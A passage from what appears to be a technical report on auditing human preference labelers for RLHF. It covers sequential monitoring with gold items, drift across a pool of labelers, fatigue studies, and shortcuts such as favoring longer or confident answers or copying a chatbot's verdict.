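| 30% of the time | +0.53 | −0.36 |

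Missing an easy item raises a labeler's alarm score more than missing a hard one, and answering a hard item correctly lowers it more than answering an easy one correctly. This keeps a batch of hard new gold items from setting off alarms across the pool, as long as the difficulty estimates are accurate. The estimates should come from trusted labelers whose work has not changed. If the auditor estimates difficulty from the whole pool's answers and the pool becomes careless, the items will appear to have become harder.

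The same arithmetic works for anchor comparisons, which have no right answer. The auditor runs one total to detect a rise in the preference rate and another to detect a fall. If 40 labelers each answer five anchors a day, a total set to detect a rise from 40% to 45% would take about three working days at level 4, with a false alarm about every ten weeks. Running both totals would about double the frequency of false alarms. This method makes much better use of the anchors than comparing two weekly rates by eye, but it requires a reliable starting rate.

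### Moving averages and change-point models

A simpler method is to repeat the 42-item test on each new block of gold items and flag anyone who misses 11 or more. That produces a false alarm about every 1,050 items, close to the CUSUM's rate at level 4. But most declines start partway through a block, so the good answers at the beginning of the block dilute the bad ones at the end. On average, this method takes about 56 items to detect the fall to 70%, compared with 42 for the CUSUM.

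A moving average lets the auditor check a labeler's latest 42 answers after every gold item instead of waiting for a block to end. However, checking 42 times as often creates more opportunities for false alarms, which rise to roughly one every 400 items unless the auditor also sets a stricter alarm threshold. The window length has to suit the type of decline. In a long window, old answers hide a sudden collapse for days, while in a short one a slow decline is hard to tell from ordinary variation. A moving average is still worth plotting because anyone can read it.

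Both the moving average with a fixed pass mark and the CUSUM need a known starting accuracy. If a labeler has always been 80% accurate and the auditor assumes 85%, the CUSUM at level 4 will raise a false alarm about every 175 items. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) compares the CUSUM with a change-point model, which is meant for cases where the starting accuracy is unknown.

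A change-point model splits a labeler's record at every possible point and compares her accuracy before and after each split. Suppose she misses 8 of her first 60 gold items and 13 of the next 40. Her error rate has risen from 13% to 33%, a difference of about 2.3 standard errors. If the auditor had chosen that split beforehand, for example because the instructions changed that day, the evidence would be fairly strong. But the model compares 99 possible splits and selects the one with the largest difference, which will often exceed 2 standard errors by chance. The model therefore needs a higher threshold, which takes more data to reach.

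A change-point model is safer for a new labeler because the auditor knows little about her usual accuracy. Once she has answered a few hundred gold items, the CUSUM is simpler and its alarms are easier to explain. Neither method can identify the cause of a change.

### Declines that attention checks missed

A labeler's work can get worse without the record showing it, even when the auditor runs checks throughout. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, reanalyzed the work of 2,571 people who had each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories, such as cats and trucks. The labelers averaged 94.9% accuracy. Each also got ten attention checks, mixed in with the photographs, and had to score at least 75% on them to pass.

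Of the 2,571 people, 18 were more than 10 percentage points less accurate on the second 100 photographs than on the first 100. Nine of the 18 passed the attention checks. Other people stayed accurate on the same photographs, so harder photographs don't explain the drops. Chance could explain a few of them. If everyone's true accuracy were 95%, we would expect one or two people to show a drop this large, and somewhat more if some people were less accurate.

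Mou and colleagues studied three of the 18 closely:

| Labeler | Attention checks passed | Accuracy during the session |
|---|---|---|
| 454 | 6 of 10 | Almost perfect for about 120 photographs, then a sharp collapse |
| 1004 | 9 of 10 | A drop to about 15% around photographs 100 to 120, then a full recovery |
| 54 | 8 of 10 | Some early improvement, a long nearly perfect stretch, then a decline and partial recovery |

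The checks caught the collapse but not the other two changes, which the researchers consider more typical of a diligent person whose reliability varies. With ten checks in 200 photographs, a lapse of 20 photographs by Labeler 1004 would include only about one check. Even if she failed it, that would add just 0.69 to a CUSUM. If every photograph had counted as a gold item, the same CUSUM would have raised an alarm after about seven bad answers. At ordinary gold rates, an auditor is unlikely to catch a lapse this short, but it also affects few labels.

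These changes happened within one session, so they may be closer to fatigue or boredom than to drift. Sorting photographs also leaves little room for a person's criteria to change. The study is therefore better evidence of the limits of sparse checks than of how labelers change over months.

Mou and colleagues used the three accuracy curves to simulate people working with a program that either labels a photograph itself or passes it to the person. Programs that accounted for changes in the person's accuracy over time did better than one that did not. For labeler 454, overall accuracy rose from 90.4% to 93.7% with a version that also used the person's recent results. But that version had learned the shape of the curve during training, and hiding the recent results from it lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. An auditor doesn't know in advance when a real labeler will falter, so the gain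 is weak evidence of how well recent results alone would reveal a new decline.

The researchers also warn that employers could use records of a person's correctness to monitor individual workers, and they recommend using the records only to decide which cases to pass on. But an audit of preference labelers needs such records to monitor individual labelers, so labelers should at least know what the auditor keeps and how it can affect them.

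### When the whole pool moves together

Agreement between labelers is a poor way to detect a change they all share. If 70% of labelers prefer the gentler of two replies to a distressed user, and two months later 80% do, the chance that two randomly chosen labelers agree rises from 58% to 68%. An auditor who tracks only agreement would conclude that quality had improved.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that drift could arise when labelers work under prolonged stress or with distressing material, which may change the answers they reward. Labelers under the same conditions may then shift in the same direction. The paper has no data to test this, and it acknowledges that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, with less from ranking answers.

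A shift that labelers share doesn't average out as labels accumulate, whatever its cause, just as a shared preference for longer answers doesn't. Shared influences also make a large pool less informative than it looks. If any two labelers' errors have a correlation of 0.05, for example, 40 labelers give about as much information as 14 independent ones.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets often include the time of each label but do not reliably identify who gave it, and usually omit workload, breaks and what the labeler saw earlier. Without labelers' identities, an outside researcher cannot tell whether people's judgments changed or different people were working. A developer can easily record all of this during a campaign, but may find it impossible to reconstruct later.

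Hidden repeats can reveal a change shared by many labelers because they compare each labeler with her own past choices. The auditor should use two gaps between repeats, such as two days and eight weeks. A careless labeler will contradict herself at both gaps, while a labeler whose criteria have changed slowly will be about as consistent as before over two days but less so over eight weeks.

The direction of the changes also helps detect drift. If a labeler reverses 30 of her old choices through slips and close calls, about half should move toward the longer answer. If 24 do, luck is an unlikely explanation, since it would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, only about once in 700 times. If most of the pool shows the same pattern on the same old comparisons, the pool has drifted.

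The auditor should compare each labeler's consistency with that labeler's own earlier rate, because a single low score is weak evidence of drift. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the typical labeler was routinely inconsistent across pairs of prompts with similar meanings, though some of those differences may have been reasonable, since the prompts were not exact repeats.

Researchers can drift too. If a researcher reads hundreds of the policy's answers alongside the labelers, his standards may shift with theirs, and agreement on spot checks will stay high despite the drift. Before the campaign starts, the researchers should discuss and record their choices on a set of comparisons, then keep those choices as a fixed reference. If they later decide that some of the choices were wrong, they should record that as a change in the instructions.

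### Matching signals to causes

No single signal separates all the possible causes, but several signals together often narrow them down. The table below assumes that the instructions and the gold and anchor comparisons have stayed the same, and that the auditor uses old comparisons for the hidden repeats. Real campaigns may have two causes at once, so the patterns only suggest where to look first.

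| Cause | Gold score | Agreement between labelers | Anchor rate | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One labeler drifts | Falls for her if the gold items involve the criteria that changed | Usually falls between her and her colleagues; barely moves for the pool | Moves for her if the anchors involve those criteria; barely moves for the pool | Falls for her over long gaps but not short ones |
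| The pool drifts together | Falls for many labelers if the gold items involve those criteria | May hold steady or rise | Moves the same way for most labelers if the anchors involve those criteria | Falls for most labelers over long gaps, with changes in the same direction |
| Ordinary items get harder | Steady | Falls across the pool on new items | Steady | Steady on old items |
| Gold items go out of date | Falls on particular items if their answers are no longer right; rises if labelers learn to recognize them | Steady on ordinary items | Steady | Steady |

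## Whether long work makes labelers careless

Weekly scores can completely hide fatigue that sets in during the day. If a labeler gets 90% of gold items right in the morning and 80% late in the afternoon, her weekly score will hold steady at 85%. Fatigue might also build up slowly over months of the same task, and a weekly score should show that. The best records of long labeling work deal with this slower fatigue, and they cover people who labeled photographs and tweets.

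### Nine months of image labeling

In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) analyzed about nine million labels that Amazon Mechanical Turk workers had made for a large collection of photographs. Some workers described parts of a photograph, some wrote questions and answers about it, and some checked whether others' questions and answers were right. The descriptions took nine months to collect, and the questions and the checks took three months each.

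The researchers followed everyone who completed at least 100 tasks, from each person's first task to her last.

| Task | People followed | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing parts of photographs | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Individuals changed by about 3 percentage points, a little more than these averages suggest, but some improved while others got worse. The checkers also became about 25% faster, from 4.5 seconds per item to under 3.4, without losing accuracy.

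A description or answer counted as correct if at least two of three other labelers approved it. If these voters had become more lenient over the months, measured accuracy could have stayed level while quality fell. But when Hata and colleagues sent 15,000 items to new voters six months later, the majority verdict was the same 99.3% of the time.

The accuracy figures missed one kind of decline. About 7% of the people writing descriptions and 2% of those writing questions settled into generic phrases that would fit almost any photograph. The phrases were true, so the voters approved them. The researchers found these people by counting how many different two-word sequences each person used, a check that can't be applied to preference labelers who only click.

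A person's average accuracy on her first five question-writing tasks predicted her accuracy on the last tenth of her tasks with an average error of 3.4 points, compared with 6.9 points from assuming that everyone was average. Each task asked for 14 questions and answers, so the prediction rested on about 70 judged items. A preference labeler who gets one gold item in every 20 comparisons would need 1,400 comparisons, or seven working days at 200 a day, to judge 70 gold items.

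### People who could stop when they were tired

The people in this study chose their own hours and could leave whenever they liked. Hata and colleagues suggest that they may have taken breaks or quit when they felt tired, in which case much of the work they would have done while tired never entered the data. Only about 10% of the workforce was still working in the final week. The 100-task minimum also excluded three-quarters of the people who wrote descriptions and about 95% of those who wrote or checked questions.

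The result still has some value because the researchers followed each person to her last task. A long decline before quitting should have shown up at the end of her record, and on average it didn't. But we can't tell from the data how the same people would have done if a shift had required them to keep working. Hata and colleagues cite Air Force research in which airmen's thinking and physical condition kept deteriorating during long mandatory shifts. A contractor with a daily quota has less freedom to stop than someone on Mechanical Turk, though more than an airman on duty.

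Most people in the study didn't work for very long either. Among those who wrote at least 100 sets of descriptions, the median person worked about 23 hours in total, which a full-time preference labeler would reach on her third day. The busiest 1% are more relevant, since they averaged about 45 eight-hour days. The researchers also didn't break their results down by time of day, so someone whose work got worse every evening and recovered every morning would have looked steady.

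### Three students and seven batches of tweets

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports a much steeper decline. Three students labeled tweets in Setswana, a southern African language they all spoke natively, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After training on 65 tweets, they labeled seven batches of 500 between mid-March and late May.

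The researchers measured agreement with a version of kappa that treats every label as equally likely by chance. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. With five labels, this corresponds to a fall in raw agreement from about 94% to 68%. More than half of the drop came between the fourth batch and the fifth. Kappa for the whole campaign was still 0.76, which counts as excellent on the usual scale for this measure, so a team that calculated it only at the end would have missed the decline.

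Abdulmumin and colleagues looked for signs that the students had begun to label without thinking by counting runs, which are unbroken sequences of the same label. The average run grew from 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was steady for two students and weaker for the third. The same two also produced more runs of five or longer from the fifth batch on, when agreement fell most.

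This fits declining attention, but long runs can have other causes. In the finished dataset, about 15% of tweets were positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. If tweets in those proportions arrive in random order, a careful labeler's runs will average about 1.6. The low starting values came from only 65 tweets, so a figure of 1.4 or 1.5 could easily be chance. Runs can also lengthen because a student's criteria drift, even if she still reads every tweet carefully. If she came to label 60% of tweets neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive, her runs would average 1.85. A change in the tweets is a less likely explanation, because all three students labeled the same ones and the third student's runs grew less.

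The paper is inconsistent about evidence that could have helped to settle this. It reports that confusion between negative and neutral grew in the later batches, but also that this confusion was stable and that disagreement spread across all the labels. Growing confusion between those two labels would suggest that the students' criteria had diverged, while more disagreement across all labels would suggest inattention.

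### Agreement and labeling at the same time

The strongest pattern in the tweet study concerns timing. Abdulmumin and colleagues grouped the tweets by the time between the first student's label and the last student's.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 minute to 1 hour | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

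The researchers suggest that people who label at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases similarly. They recommend that everyone finish a batch within a short window, such as 48 hours, or even label the same items together in a live session.

Closer timing may not have caused the higher agreement. The average gap was under a day in the first two batches and over 20 days in the last, so many of the tweets labeled close together probably came from early in the campaign, when agreement was high anyway. The later batches also coincided with tests, deadlines and the end of the semester, which could have made the students slower to finish and less attentive. To separate timing from these influences, the researchers would have to compare short and long gaps within the same batch.

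A kappa of 0.98 is also suspiciously high for this task, because the researchers themselves say that the most common disagreement often came from real ambiguity. The students could not see one another's labels, but three people who reach the same tweet within a minute may well be sitting together, and the researchers don't report whether they talked. Even if they didn't, a shared mood could raise agreement without improving the labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk see this danger in preference labelers' shared working conditions.

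### Practice and speed

Some labelers improve with practice. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people look for techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-generated dialogues about pressure on adolescents. Ten were psychologists or communication experts, and the other 15 were teachers, parents and adolescents. Each person labeled 30 dialogues, then about 175 more over two weeks, then the original 30 again without seeing the earlier labels.

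The average time per dialogue fell from 6.56 minutes to 5.86. People may have remembered some of the repeated dialogues, but they also got faster during the two weeks of new ones. Agreement among the experts rose slightly, from 0.383 to 0.405 on a kappa-like scale. Among the others it barely changed, from 0.290 to 0.286. The change for the whole group was small enough to be due to chance.

Markiewicz and colleagues interpret the changes as growing competence, particularly among the experts. They had no correct answers to confirm this, so they tested whether the later labels were more useful to a language model. DeepSeek-V3.2's labels for the main set overlapped better with people's labels when the 30 examples it was shown came from the second round (0.536) rather than the first (0.521). But the same people had labeled the main set after a session that answered their questions about the task,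 and they had labeled only the first 30 dialogues before that session. The later examples may have worked better simply because they reflected the same understanding of the task as the main set.

People also found the work about a fifth more demanding at the end than at the start, even though they were faster and more confident. How tired a labeler feels is therefore an uncertain guide to the quality of her work. The whole job took roughly 23 hours spread over four weeks, so it provides little evidence about the effects of long days.

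All three studies found that people speed up, and none gives good reason to treat speed alone as carelessness. In the tweet study, the median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under nine by the sixth batch. The largest increase in speed came between the first and second batches, while agreement held steady. Tweets on which all three students agreed took about as long to label as the others. A ten-second minimum set during training would have flagged more than half the labels in the sixth batch, so time limits need updating as labelers gain practice.

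### What is known about preference comparisons

Few studies have measured fatigue in preference comparisons, and the most direct measurement is close to unusable. Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, divided 15 professional labelers into three groups of five. One group simply picked the better of two model answers, and the quality of its labels reportedly fell by 0.08 per hour. The decline was 0.06 for a group that used a five-point scale and 0.03 for a group that used Du's slider system. The paper doesn't explain how it measured quality. If 0.08 means eight percentage points of accuracy, a labeler who started at 90% would be down to 50%, the same as guessing, after five hours, which is hard to believe of professionals.

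Experiments with similar tasks found less fatigue, but the work was much shorter. In a conjoint survey, people choose repeatedly between options described by lists of features, such as two candidates for office. *The Number of Choice Tasks and Survey Satisficing in Conjoint Experiments* gave people up to 30 such choices, a small part of a preference labeler's day, and found "detectable but quite limited" increases in careless answering. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) asked people which of two documents a human had written without AI help. Their accuracy was about the same in the first, middle and last third of the session. That question has a correct answer, unlike many preference comparisons.

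Researchers can check for boredom by looking for labelers who keep choosing the same side. *Howzat?* (2024) used this check on experts comparing programming hints for beginners and concluded that they had taken the task seriously. *SIPO* (2025), a study of image generators, discarded responses from people who chose the same side almost every time.

Shorter runs are harder to interpret. If software places the answers at random, a careful labeler's choices of left and right will look like coin tosses, with an average run of two. At 200 comparisons a day, she will produce about six runs of five or more each day, and a run of ten or more about once every five days. In a pool of 40 labelers, the auditor should therefore expect seven or eight runs of ten or more every day. A rise in a labeler's average run length over several weeks is better evidence of carelessness than one long run.

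### Order within a session

The texts a labeler has just seen can change her judgment even when she isn't tired. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one labeler noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, she gave the next ones lower subjectivity scores than she might have otherwise. This effect, like the shifting 1-to-10 scores in OpenAI's 2019 project, should be weaker when a labeler chooses between two answers.

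Ratings can also move steadily over a session. *Effects of Test Duration in Subjective Listening Tests* found that people's ratings of artificial sounds rose slightly toward the end of a long test, possibly because they had got used to the sounds. If a developer always tested its newest model last, an effect like this would make the model look better than it was. The usual remedy is to shuffle the items separately for each labeler. This keeps the effect from favoring one model, though it doesn't correct individual labels.

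Order also matters within a single comparison. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found a recency bias when people rated spoken answers. Shuffling the two answers helps here too.

A labeler's judgments can change between sessions. Zamaraeva and colleagues, who labeled uses of "rather than" as annoying or acceptable, checked whether the share they marked annoying changed as they worked. One researcher's share was flat after the first fifth of the items. The other marked 5.6% of uses in papers from 2026 as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, with no trend inside either batch. Fatigue would more likely have caused a gradual change within each batch. The team labeled the two batches on different days and analyzed the first before starting the second, so the results may have influenced the researcher's later labels.

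### Gold and breaks during the day

An auditor can cover the whole session by putting one gold item at a random position in every block of 20. The software should also choose each gold item at random, because if the afternoon's gold items are harder than the morning's, the labelers will seem to have tired when they haven't.

Even then, a single labeler's record accumulates slowly. Suppose labelers judge 25 comparisons an hour for eight hours, and each gets two or three gold items in the first two hours and two or three in the last two. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 85% accuracy to 70% between those periods, the auditor needs about 120 gold items from each period, which would take one labeler almost ten weeks. A pool of 40 labelers judges 100 gold items per period every day, so the auditor could detect a much smaller fall across the pool, from 85% to 80%, in about nine working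 days. It makes sense to measure fatigue across the whole pool first, then change everyone's schedule if necessary.

An auditor can run a similar test with hidden repeats, but people change their minds even when they are rested. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 preference comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. An auditor who repeated morning comparisons in the evening and found 68% consistency could not conclude that fatigue was the cause. She should instead repeat some morning comparisons on a later morning and others on a later evening, after the same number of days. Detecting a ten-point difference in consistency between the morning and evening repeats would take about 365 of each, or about nine of each per labeler in a pool of 40.

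Timestamps help with this even when nobody recorded the schedule. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest using the gaps between labels to work out when each session began and how long it lasted, and tracking how many recent prompts dealt with distressing subjects. If labelers' choices shift after an hour of conversations about self-harm but not after an hour of cooking questions, the material is a more likely cause than the length of the session.

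None of these studies establishes how long a preference labeler can safely work without a break. Some teams let labelers decide when to rest, as the SIPO researchers did during 200 comparisons. The freedom to stop may be one reason the Mechanical Turk workers stayed accurate. However, Hata and colleagues cite a data-entry study in which people misjudged how much rest they needed and performed worse after returning. A team could test fixed breaks by randomly assigning them to half the pool for two weeks and comparing gold scores late in the day. Comparing only people who chose to take breaks with people who didn't would be misleading, because labelers may take more breaks on days when they are already tired. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend a rest break or a discussion when a labeler's average run gets too long. They suggest a limit of 1.8 for their tweets, but the limit would have to be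 higher for choices between left and right, where an average of 2 is normal.

Hata and colleagues recommend giving fewer gold items to people who have proved reliable, and their data support this for simple factual tasks in which people choose their own hours. The evidence is weaker for preference labelers on fixed shifts, so a team should first confirm that its own labelers stay accurate late in the day. It should also keep some spot checks for the labelers it trusts most, because the people who wrote generic descriptions still scored high on accuracy.

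## Shortcuts that gold items miss

The workers who wrote generic photo descriptions had found an easy way to get the voters' approval, and a preference labeler can take a similar shortcut by using a simple rule to choose between answers. Most gold items are easy pairs, in which the better answer often looks better too, perhaps because it is longer, more fluent or more confident. The worse one might be a muddled paragraph or a one-line refusal. A labeler who notices only these surface cues can score well on gold items without weighing the answers' content.

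### When the longer answer is usually right

Suppose the longer answer is right on 85% of gold items but only 55% of close pairs, where "right" means the answer researchers would settle on after discussion. A labeler who always picks the longer answer scores 85% on gold items, which earlier examples treated as acceptable, and passes the 42-item test 96% of the time. If four-fifths of her ordinary work is close pairs and the rest resembles the gold items, she is right on only 61% of it.

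The auditor can expose her by scoring her separately on gold items where the correct answer is longer and those where it is shorter. The table compares her with a labeler who reads everything and makes random mistakes.

| | Longer answer right (85 items) | Shorter answer right (15 items) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the longer answer | 85 | 0 | 85 |
| Reads both, with random mistakes | 72 | 13 | 85 |

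In this report, "counter-cue gold" means gold items on which a surface rule gives the wrong answer. A few are enough to catch a labeler who always follows the rule, because that labeler will miss all of them, while a labeler with 85% accuracy would miss three in a row only about once in 300 times.

A labeler who uses the rule only part of the time is harder to spot. Suppose careful labelers get 95% of both kinds of item right, and one labeler reads carefully half the time and picks the longer answer the other half. On this pool she scores 90%, and with the same error rates as in earlier sections, the auditor would need about 150 gold items to tell her from a careful colleague. If the shorter answer is right on half the gold, her score falls to 72.5% and about 15 items are enough. In a balanced pool, picking either the longer or the shorter answer does no better than chance, so labelers gain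 nothing by guessing that some items are traps.

Researchers can make counter-cue gold items by pairing a sound short answer with a long one that contains a serious mistake. Each cue needs to be balanced separately, and covering every combination of length, confidence and formatting takes eight kinds of item. Researchers should base the pass mark on trusted labelers' scores on the same items, because these cues can sway attentive readers too.

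Tests of reward models show how much a good score can depend on cues such as style. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested reward models on a benchmark that varies the style of the better and worse answers. One older model chose the better answer 88.9% of the time in the easy condition and 42.1% in the hard one. Guessing would have given about 50%, so style was probably leading it to the wrong answer in the hard condition. One of the team's new models fell only from 97.0% to 86.5%.

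### The copying summarizers of 2019

In OpenAI's 2019 project, labelers may have used such a rule without anyone catching it. After training, the policies summarized mostly by copying whole sentences from the source. One of two explanations Ziegler and colleagues offer is that copying was the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and the original model's summaries were accurate when it copied. Labelers who followed the instructions would therefore have rewarded copying.

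The researchers doubted that this was the full explanation, because labelers also preferred copied text to summaries that people had written. Labelers preferred the trained policy's summaries to the human ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, and the first three sentences of the source did even better, at 97% and 89%. The other explanation is that some labelers mainly checked whether a summary was copied, which is quick and easy. Ziegler and colleagues say they failed to detect and penalize this.

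The hidden benchmark items probably couldn't have exposed a labeler who was just looking for copied text. The items came from the original model, whose copied summaries were the safe choice, so that labeler would often have picked the same answer as the trusted labelers. A better test would have paired an accurate paraphrase with a copied but unimportant sentence.

Ziegler and colleagues measured agreement rates on summaries of Reddit posts and on a task in which labelers chose the most positive continuation of a story. Each item had four options.

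| Who agreed | Story continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers with one another | 38% ± 2 | 46% ± 2 |
| A researcher with a labeler | 44% ± 5 | 38% ± 5 |
| Researchers with one another | 62% ± 5 | 61% ± 5 |
| Random choices | 25% | 25% |

A version of the effort model can test whether carelessness alone would produce these figures. Suppose a labeler judges as a researcher would on a share θ of the summaries and guesses on the rest. Researchers agreed with each other 36 points more often than chance, so the model gives

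agreement with a researcher = 0.25 + 0.36θ

agreement between labelers = 0.25 + 0.36θ²

The observed 38% agreement with a researcher implies that θ is about 0.36. At that value, labelers should have agreed with one another about 30% of the time, but they agreed 46% of the time. For the story continuations, the same calculation predicts 35%, close to the actual 38%. Labelers therefore seem to have shared a way of judging summaries that the researchers didn't use, which may have been looking for copied text.

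This is still weak evidence of a convention. The prediction of 30% assumes that labelers were careful on different items. If they were all careful on the same items, they could have agreed with one another as often as with a researcher, which would leave a gap of only 8 points to explain. The margins look like standard errors for a sample of 100 items. If they are, chance would produce a gap of 8 points or more, in either direction, about one time in seven.

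The sample also came entirely from the original model, so it can't show how labelers judged the trained policies' copied summaries. Even if the convention was real, it may not have been a shortcut. Labelers may have honestly valued different things from the researchers, or Scale's filter may have created the similarity by keeping freelancers who agreed with the trusted labelers.

The paper is also inconsistent about what the 38% and 46% figures measure. In the main text they are the rates at which researchers agreed with labelers, but in the appendix they are the rates at which labelers agreed with one another. The appendix is probably right, since it lists every rate with its margin. If the main text were right, there would be no sign of a shared convention in the summaries.

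### Confident wording

Passing a hidden check does little to show that a labeler can resist confident wording. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) recruited native English speakers with perfect approval records on Prolific. As a hidden check, they paired some answers with an answer to a different prompt. The workers rated the mismatched answer lower more than 97% of the time, so most were clearly paying attention.

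In a second experiment with a similar setup, the researchers told language models to answer either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way. Workers, who were told to look facts up, marked factual errors, and the researchers checked a subset of the answers themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

| Style of answer | Workers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
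| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Unmodified | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

If every error the workers marked was real, they found more than half of the errors in the cautious answers and about a tenth of the errors in the assertive ones. The exact ratio is uncertain because the percentages appear to rest on only 50 to 60 answers per style, checked by researchers who knew what they were testing. But the workers marked far fewer errors in the assertive answers, and the researchers' sample shows no sign that those answers were more accurate.

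People also gave higher quality ratings to answers that seemed more assertive (correlation 0.68), although good answers may simply sound more assertive. They preferred longer answers too, until repetition became a problem.

Adding a separate question about accuracy may not solve this. Workers marked more factual errors in answers paired with the wrong prompt, even though the mismatch doesn't make a fact false. Hosking and colleagues suspect that a poor first impression affected the later judgments. But when people checked for specific errors before giving an overall score, their scores followed those errors more closely. A campaign could therefore ask about errors first, though labelers would also learn from the questions what to value.

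A later experiment found a smaller effect. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed each of 800 Mechanical Turk workers one model-written explanation of a moral verdict about a pictured scene. Some explanations were sound, while others left out a step, contradicted themselves or invented a detail. The researchers also varied whether the wording was hedged, neutral or confident. Workers reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. These averages seem to include the sound explanations, so part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms. Detection rates were stable when the researchers excluded fast responses, so rushing doesn't seem to explain the missed errors.

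Confident wording hardly changed how much people agreed with the verdict or trusted the model, so the experiment doesn't establish that such wording would change which of two answers a labeler prefers. Hedging may matter more when it marks every wrong statement and no correct ones. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted 59% of wrong statements as originally worded and 34% with hedges placed this way. Hedges based on a model's own uncertainty had no significant effect.

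An auditor can test whether labelers favor confident answers by including gold items in which the confident answer contains a checkable error and the hedged one is correct. Some labelers will fail these items even after reading every word, so a failure may call for training in fact-checking.

### How people read the answers

Software can also record how long a labeler takes, which side she picks and how far she scrolls. If the end of a long answer never appeared on her screen, she can't have read it, although she may also have ignored text that did appear. When software places the answers at random, a careful labeler has less than a 1% chance of choosing the same side at least 120 times in 200.

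de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded reading in much finer detail. They blurred the text of 1,000 preference comparisons and had people move the mouse over the words to reveal them. Each of 300 people judged ten comparisons, so every comparison had three readers. The researchers then compared the behavior of pairs of readers who agreed with that of pairs who didn't.

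| Behavior | Result |
|---|---|
| Returning to a section already read | More common among people who agreed |
| Going back and forth between the two answers | More common among people who disagreed |
| Time spent on the answers | 315 milliseconds per word when people agreed, 338 when they disagreed |
| Share of words read | 58% when people agreed, 57% when they disagreed |

The difference in reading time is about six seconds for two answers of average length. A close pair could easily cause slow reading, going back and forth, and disagreement together, so none of these behaviors is a good sign of carelessness. On average, people showed no preference for either side, but a few could have favored the left and a few others the right.

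People often stopped reading before the end, especially in the answer they rejected. They skipped about 22 words of it on average, compared with 16 in the answer they chose. Stopping early is usually reasonable, because a few lines may be enough to show that an answer is bad, but readers can miss a serious mistake in the last paragraph. de Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later part of an answer. Some gold items should also have their decisive mistake near the end.

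The researchers suggest flagging labels made after abnormally fast reading as potentially low quality, but their results give little support for this. People who agreed were slightly faster, and the study didn't test extreme speeds. Flagging fast readers can also do harm. A pharmacist comparing two answers about a painkiller may see a dangerous dose in the second line of one and choose the other after 15 seconds, so her timing would look the same as that of someone who skimmed.

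Suppose four of 40 labelers are specialists who work twice as fast as the rest, and two others are equally fast because they skim. A speed cutoff would flag all six, and removing them would cut the four specialists too. If the team enforced a minimum time instead, all six could leave the page open until it passed. It makes more sense to give fast labelers extra counter-cue gold items in their own subject, which the specialists should pass and the skimmers should fail.

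### Copying a chatbot's verdict

Pasting both answers into a chatbot and copying its choice is also an easy rule for a labeler to follow, but it works much better than judging by length. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, picked the expected answer on 86.7% of pairs in a standard benchmark covering chat, safety and reasoning. It matched people's choices on 67.7% of pairs in another benchmark made from real preferences. A labeler who copied its choices would pass gold items like those in the first benchmark about as often as someone with 85% accuracy.

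Attention checks and planted mistakes are no safer. Two language models passed the check on long summaries, described earlier, that most labelers failed. Park and colleagues gave six models the same flawed explanations that they had shown to people:

| Flaw in the explanation | People who reported an error | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 69% | 70–94% |
| Invented detail | 66% | 50–88% |
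| Missing step | 39% | 30–68% |

If gold items relied on contradictions, a labeler who copied one of these models would usually outscore one who read the text herself. Missing steps were hard for both people and models, so gold items based on them would be a better test of both.

A developer can't tell from the labels how many people delegate the work, and agreement rates may not show it either. Suppose ten of 40 labelers copy the same chatbot and so always agree with one another. They agree with honest labelers 68% of the time, and honest labelers agree with each other 73% of the time. Average agreement across all pairs is still about 73%, even though the ten have given the same chatbot's opinion ten times. The reward model then learns the chatbot's preferences from labels that the developer believes are human.

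The auditor can find such a group by looking at agreement between individual labelers instead of the average. She can also run common chatbots on shared items that are close calls and look for labelers who match one chatbot far more often than their colleagues do. Easy pairs are useless for this test because everyone gives the same answer. A high match rate doesn't prove copying, because an honest labeler may share a chatbot's tastes.

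### When AI help is allowed

Some campaigns let labelers use AI. *Skywork-Reward-V2* allowed its labelers to consult search engines and language models but not to rely completely on a model. They had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run code to see if it worked, and they made the final judgment themselves.

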